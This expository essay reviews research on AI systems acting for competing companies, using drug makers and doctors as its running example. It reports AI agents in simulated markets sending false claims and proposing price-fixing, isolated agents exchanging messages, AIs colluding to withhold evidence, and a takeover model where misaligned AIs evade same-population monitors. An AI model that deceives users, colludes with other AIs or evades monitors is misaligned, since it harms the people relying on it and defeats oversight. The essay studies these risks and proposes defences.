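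They can do this because each company can give up some income from one hospital in return for more from the other. With only one user and a perfectly aligned market, repetition alone does no harm. In the example of two drug makers who care twice as much about sales as about patients, either maker can get 2/3 in every period by having its AI name the better drug. Neither will accept less on average, and if both value the future equally, the earlier calculation still shows that every patient gets the better drug.

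Payments between the makers can change this. Suppose each maker earns 1 when a patient gets the better drug, and maker 1 also earns 10 for each sale of its own drug, while maker 2 earns 2. The market is still perfectly aligned, because giving maker 2 five times maker 1's weight cancels their biases. If the AIs are honest, the makers earn an average of 6 and 2 per patient. If both AIs stay silent and the doctor always prescribes drug 1, the makers earn 10.5 and 0.5. Maker 1 could then pay maker 2 3 per patient for its silence, leaving them with 7.5 and 3.5. Both makers would earn more than they do with honest AIs, but the doctor would prescribe the better drug only half the time.

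### What AI agents do in simulated markets

Most experiments on collusion between AI agents concern prices. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) describes several. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found tacit collusion among language models that set prices and could see each other's prices. Keppo and colleagues (2026) found that this collusion weakened when the agents differed as much as they typically do in real deployments.

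Li and colleagues examined 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses. The emails came from 20 simulations with 13 leading models, each covering a simulated year. The researchers told the agents to run their businesses profitably but gave them no guidance on honesty or collusion. A model judge, supported by checks against the simulation's records, classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned. Most of these contained false factual claims, and a minority proposed collusion. In one such proposal, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 invited an agent running Gemini 3 Pro to align prices at $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

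Dishonesty also tended to spread. An agent that had received a misaligned email had 1.65 times the odds of sending one in reply. More capable models were no more likely than weaker ones to send such emails. Li and colleagues counted what the agents wrote, whether or not they acted on it, so the figures don't show how often a price agreement would have lasted.

These experiments apply to medical advice only by analogy. A shop can see a rival's price and match it the same day. A company can less easily see what a rival's AI tells a doctor in private, so collusion to withhold evidence should be harder to enforce. But doctors may never find out that their AIs are withholding evidence, whereas they can see the price when they pay too much.

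### Ways to break the silence

Protocols with private, parallel conversations assume that the AIs can't coordinate with one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages. Stricter separation would help against AIs that coordinate during a conversation, but someone with control of the computers has to enforce it. Separation wouldn't stop companies from agreeing before deployment that their AIs will withhold information.

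Secrecy about what each company tells its users could help more. If a company takes *k* years to notice that its rival has broken the silence, the silence lasts only if δ^*k* is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.9, a seven-year delay would be enough to end it. But in the hospital example the rival would notice almost at once, because hospital 1 would stop sending patients to its clinic.

A new provider can end the silence if it has different interests. A company that earned money from correct treatment and owned no clinic would tell both hospitals the strain, but one with its own clinic might also stay silent. Keppo and colleagues' finding gives some support for seeking out providers that differ, although this evidence, too, comes only from pricing. This solution needs no outside enforcer unless the existing companies can exclude or buy the newcomer.

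Paying for outcomes can also end the silence. Suppose each hospital pays its favoured company a bonus *t* when the hospital treats the patient correctly. Silence then lasts only if δ is at least 1/2 + 3*t*/2, so a bonus slightly above 1/3 ends it however patient the companies are. Payments between the companies wouldn't restore it, because the two would now earn more in total by informing a hospital than by keeping it uninformed. The hospital would keep about 0.67 of its gain, compared with 0.1 under silence.

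This calculation assumes that the hospital can observe whether the treatment was right and that the companies respond to the bonus. The language models in Galanis's markets often failed to act in their own financial interest, so the assumption about the bonus needs testing. The hospital can make this arrangement without a regulator if a court would uphold the contract.

Competition law is the obvious outside remedy for collusion. Li and colleagues note that under American and European law, an agreement between competitors to fix prices or divide customers is illegal even if they never carry it out. A court has less to act on when companies stay silent without having agreed to.

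### When each user has her own AI

Cooperation between AIs isn't always bad for users. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study a setting where each person hands all her decisions to her own AI, and the AIs then interact. They separate four things that can go wrong:

- An AI's goals may differ from its user's.
- An AI may be bad at pursuing its goals.
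- The AIs' goals may conflict with one another.
- The AIs may fail to cooperate well despite their differences.

They define a measure from 0 to 1 for each and prove that the four measures are independent. Even when any three are held fixed, the fourth can take any value, depending on the game.

Perfect control of each AI doesn't guarantee a good outcome for the users. Suppose two doctors each have an AI that can share its findings or keep them private. A doctor gains 1 if the other's AI shares, and a further 0.01 if her own doesn't. Each AI has exactly its doctor's goals and plays perfectly, so it keeps its findings private whatever the other does. Each doctor then gets 0.01, although each would have got 1 if both AIs had shared. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the welfare loss in such games can come arbitrarily close to the whole range of possible welfare, even when the game has only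 one equilibrium. In another family of games, the same happens even as the AIs' goals become almost identical.

The paper's main theorem limits how far users' average welfare can fall below the best feasible level. The limit adds up losses from misalignment between users and their AIs, mistakes by individual AIs, and poor cooperation among the AIs. It also includes a term for cases where the AIs collectively give some users' interests more or less weight than the users' own welfare measure does. If each AI shares its user's preferences, and the AIs are perfectly capable both alone and together, nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. If the weights also match, the users' average welfare is as high as it can be.

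Conflict between the AIs' goals matters mainly when comparing the best feasible outcome with an ideal in which every user gets her favourite outcome at once. Sourbut and colleagues call solving all four problems "in general, both necessary and sufficient" for good outcomes. Their theorems support sufficiency under the conditions just described. Their argument for necessity uses games in which failing to solve one problem ruins the result, which doesn't show that every such failure does harm in every game.

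The theorem doesn't cover the doctor who consults rival drug makers' AIs, because she makes the final decision herself and none of the AIs represents her. Better cooperation would help two AIs that act for two doctors, but it would also help two drug companies keep a doctor uninformed. A user therefore needs to know whom the AIs serve to tell whether their cooperation is good for her.

### When AI no longer needs people

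Competition protects users only if the companies need something from them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines what happens when that need disappears. Its model treats humanity and AI as two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources. People need a share *x* to be as well off as they were before AI. The AI can produce a fraction θ of its full output without them. If the parties fail to agree, people can impose a loss equal to a fraction γ of that output.

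Mohseni proves that an AI with no concern for people will leave them better off than before only if

*x* < 1 − θ + γ.

In the paper's main illustration, *x* is one third, so if people can't impose any cost, the AI must depend on them for more than a third of its output. Even this may not be enough if the AI has most of the bargaining power.

Competition between AIs can raise people's share of output to at most 1 − θ, where θ is the fraction of output the AIs can produce without people. If that fraction is 90%, rival AIs would offer people no more than 10%, however many AIs there are, because competition doesn't make the AIs more dependent on what people contribute.

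The doctor's situation differs from the one in Mohseni's model in two ways. She can ignore every AI and still prescribe as well as before, whereas in the model a failed bargain can leave people worse off than if AI had never existed. The drug makers also need her, because only she can write the prescription. If an AI could prescribe without her, they would no longer have to win her over. So the result identifies a condition that the earlier guarantees assume, but doesn't contradict them.

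Mohseni assumes without proof that AI becomes less dependent on people and harder for them to hurt as it grows more capable. The stronger conclusion, that an independent AI would eventually have to be almost perfectly aligned, also requires assuming that the value it gets from extra resources grows without limit. In simulated cases where the AI was highly independent and had a strong bargaining position, the median alignment required, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.98 with this second assumption and 0.51 without it.

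The paper also considers a population of AIs in which those that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose aligned AIs leave a third of their resources to people and misaligned ones leave nothing. Monitors catch 90% of the misaligned AIs and take half their resources. Misaligned AIs then have an expected loss of 45%, which is more than the third they save, so they die out. But if the monitors are drawn from the same AI population, they catch a smaller share of misaligned AIs as those AIs spread. Once misaligned AIs exceed about 26% of the population, they take over.

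Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population they watch. Laws could also protect people after they have lost their bargaining power, but only if the enforcer cares about people. For now, hospitals and courts can each act as an enforcer, because AI companies need hospitals as customers and must answer to courts. Hospitals and courts would be less reliable if they used the same companies' AIs to do the checking.
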